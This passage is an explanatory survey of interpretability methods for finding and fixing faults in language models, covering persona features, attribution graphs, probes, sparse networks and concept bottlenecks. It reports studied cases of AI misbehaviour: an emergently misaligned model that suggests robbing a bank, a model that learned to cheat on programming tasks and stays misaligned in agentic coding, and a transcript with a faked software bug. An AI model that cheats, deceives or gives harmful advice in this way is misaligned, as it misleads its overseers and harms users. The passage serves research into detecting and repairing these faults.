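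The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and it doesn't show how the concepts in a list relate to each other. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. They also found that much of a model's routine processing bypasses the representations the lens can read, and they warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass them too.

### Tracing bad advice to a persona

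Training a model to do one narrow task badly can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, the resulting model suggested robbing a bank. The training data contained nothing about robbery, so reading the data wouldn't have explained the answer.

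To find out what had changed, the researchers ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the bad training and rewrote its activations with a sparse autoencoder. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million dictionary entries, they took the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each entry, limiting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of the answers became incoherent. Ten entries made the original model misbehave when added and reduced misbehaviour in the badly trained models when subtracted.

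The entry with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters typically give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the persona and also brings out the rest of its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the idea that the persona existed before the bad training. It reports finding the relevant directions before any such training, and testing them with interventions against matched random controls.

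The toxic persona explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. Steering with a different entry, for sarcasm, could cause those errors. No single entry reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applied a similar analysis to other models. Most of the 200 entries with the largest rises or falls had no apparent connection with misalignment, but a few meaningful groups recurred in every model, including entries for sarcasm, manipulation and role play.

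The internal measurement also gave an earlier signal than the behavioural test. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the toxic persona became noticeably more active once 5 per cent of the data was bad. The test questions showed no misalignment until the share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The models with 5 per cent bad data may not have had a fault, or a larger set of questions might have revealed one sooner. Either way, the signal would have given an engineer a reason to inspect the data.

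The researchers made the repair without the autoencoder. They took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on a little over a hundred examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Steering away from the persona also reduced the misbehaviour, but the steering has to be applied every time the model is used. The researchers describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew the fault, could reproduce it at will, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by only a short period of training.

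### Explaining one wrong answer

Researchers can investigate why a model gave a particular wrong answer by drawing an attribution graph, a diagram of the single computation that produced that answer. They replace parts of the network with dictionary features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, uses such a graph to explain a false answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The model's "can't answer" features are active by default and lead it to decline, but features for familiar people and facts suppress them. The graph indicated that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model couldn't recall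 any of his papers, and the model then produced a plausible title.

The researchers tested the mechanism with a name unfamiliar to the model, Michael Batkin. The model normally responds that it can't tell which sport he plays. When they activated the features for known answers, it fairly consistently answered that he plays chess. Producing the same kind of error on purpose is better evidence for the mechanism than the diagram alone. But Anthropic's researchers estimated at the time that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the dictionary fails to describe.

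Readouts of single activations can help explain wrong answers too. In one transcript from the July 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly computes 24 as the answer to a geometry problem but keeps writing 48, and submits 48. The researchers gave an automated auditor six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model was representing in them. The auditor did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with a natural language autoencoder on four transcripts, including the geometry problem. On the Russian reply, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the lens and 9.9 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder had an advantage because the researchers had used one to establish the correct answers.

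These readouts describe the model's state during the mistake, but they don't explain where the 48 comes from. Finding the source would take an intervention, like the one Anthropic made on a simpler question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

### Simpler methods

A method that explains a fault well may not be the best one for finding or fixing such faults. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. Simple methods, including asking for the concept in the prompt, beat sparse autoencoders.

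Part of the problem was choosing the right dictionary entries. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled entries with a supervised procedure, the autoencoders came close to matching a standard method of further training on the same benchmark. But a supervised procedure needs information about the target concept, and the main appeal of autoencoders was that they could find concepts without it.

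Detection gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes trained on the autoencoders' dictionary entries with probes trained on raw activations, on more than a hundred classification tasks. The autoencoder probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as one tool among others. The decision followed an experiment in detecting harmful requests, including types absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, and probes that used autoencoder entries did worse. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. In December 2025, the team argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in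 which researchers start from a measurable problem and try the simplest methods first. Barez and colleagues now treat this as one of six orientations in the field, alongside the more ambitious aim of understanding a network completely.

DeepMind's result is evidence against learned dictionaries but not against examining a model's internals, because a linear probe also uses activations. Someone must decide in advance what a probe should detect, so an autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the link between car maintenance and a toxic persona. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with their autoencoder than with simpler methods of analysing activations.

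For a known and measurable fault, developers may not need internals at all. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent repairs for ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent could try any kind of intervention that took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

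(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. They multiplied the benchmark scores for each fault together (as a geometric mean), so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

The agents mostly chose ordinary training. Against sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of their methods against power seeking trained it to prefer some answers over others. The exception was jailbreaks, for which the methods combined further training with edits to the refusal direction that Arditi's group had found. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times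 as large.

The results are not a fair comparison of training and methods that use a model's internals, because the agents followed the most common methods in the published literature and Chen and colleagues did not set out to make one. In a further experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent could only write training data. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's safety score to 65 per cent. The released version scored 72 per cent.

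The agents also started with a set of tests that measure the fault, which debuggers often lack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used when a fault is new or rare and nobody has built a benchmark for it. The toxic persona was more active even in a model that had learned to cheat at programming but showed no misalignment on the 44 questions. Internal measurements may therefore help most before a benchmark exists, and ordinary training may help most afterward.

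### Networks built to be readable

Developers can design a network so that its values are easier to read, instead of searching for meanings after training. One way is to remove most of the connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

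One circuit the researchers found determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies its value to the place where the quoted text should end. An engineer who saw the wrong sign on the second neuron would know why the model had chosen the wrong mark. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text. By studying this mechanism, the researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they used long lists to make the model fail.

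Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. But the sparse models need about 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current processors handle scattered zeros poorly. The researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas large language models have billions. They suggest training sparse models to imitate parts of existing networks, but their results were preliminary.

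A concept bottleneck gives some of a network's values a known meaning by training them to predict concepts that people have chosen. The network then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), with networks that graded knee X-rays from signs such as bone spurs and identified birds from features such as wing colour. If a doctor sees that the network has missed a bone spur, she can correct that value and get a new grade. This is close to ordinary debugging, because she knows what the value should be.

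On X-rays, the bottleneck networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. On pictures of birds, the best of them misidentified about 20 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. The greater drawback is that people have to choose the concepts and label them correctly in the training data. If the braking company had added a middle value called "speed in metres per second" and trained it on the faulty records, the value would have been wrong despite its clear name. Later research also found that a network can encode extra information in the exact size of its concept values, so that they no longer represent only the labelled concepts.

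Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues have since built a concept bottleneck into Llama 3 8B. Nobody can list every concept needed to write ordinary text, so they added unlabelled values alongside the labelled ones. A fault may lie in the unlabelled values, just as it may lie in the error nodes of a dictionary.

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weights into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a version of it in January 2025. They look for components that add up to the original weights,

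W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ,

so that each component is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. If one component handled dates and another handled French, an engineer could remove the second and check that the first still worked. Such a component describes a piece of the calculation, while a dictionary entry describes a piece of an activation.

The parts add up to the network's original weights, so the decomposition doesn't reduce the network's ability. Finding the parts took a lot of computation in the first version, which was also sensitive to its settings. Braun's group tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. A version that needs less computation followed in June 2025, with tests on slightly larger toy networks. These experiments show that the method can recover known mechanisms, but not that it can find an unknown fault in a working language model.

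### A changed behaviour or a shown cause

Repairing a fault can mean stopping it from appearing or finding and removing its cause. For example, the imagined braking network calculates the probability that a speed is in kilometres per hour. Given a speed of 36, it calculates a probability of 0.2 and predicts a braking distance of 106 metres. If the engineer sets the probability to 0 and gets 129.6 metres, then sets it to 1 and gets 10, she has good evidence that this value controls the error. Fixing it at 0 would correct the answers for drivers who enter metres per second. But the value is 0.2 because a recording device used the wrong unit, and the next network trained on those records will learn the same error unless someone corrects them.

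Researchers can also show why a repair works without knowing why the fault arose. The July 2026 paper does this for a training method meant to make Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest. The researchers interrupted records of the model's work and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?". They trained the model only on answers to these questions, then tested it without asking any. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

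After the training, the Jacobian lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly". Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22 but left the model without this training at 0.25, so the improvement depended on those directions. In a second test, on deception in role play, removing such directions reversed only part of the gain and also made the model without this training worse, so the directions explain that gain less completely.

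A model's behaviour can improve while part of the fault remains. Wang and colleagues repaired their insecure-code model by training it further on either secure code or good health advice. Both almost eliminated the general misalignment, but the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the fault's spread to other subjects.

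Another Anthropic model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become broadly misaligned. Safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when working on code as an agent. On simple programming requests, the Jacobian lens still showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its answers, though less often than before the safety training. These readings would have given an engineer a reason to keep looking even if the model had passed every conversation test.
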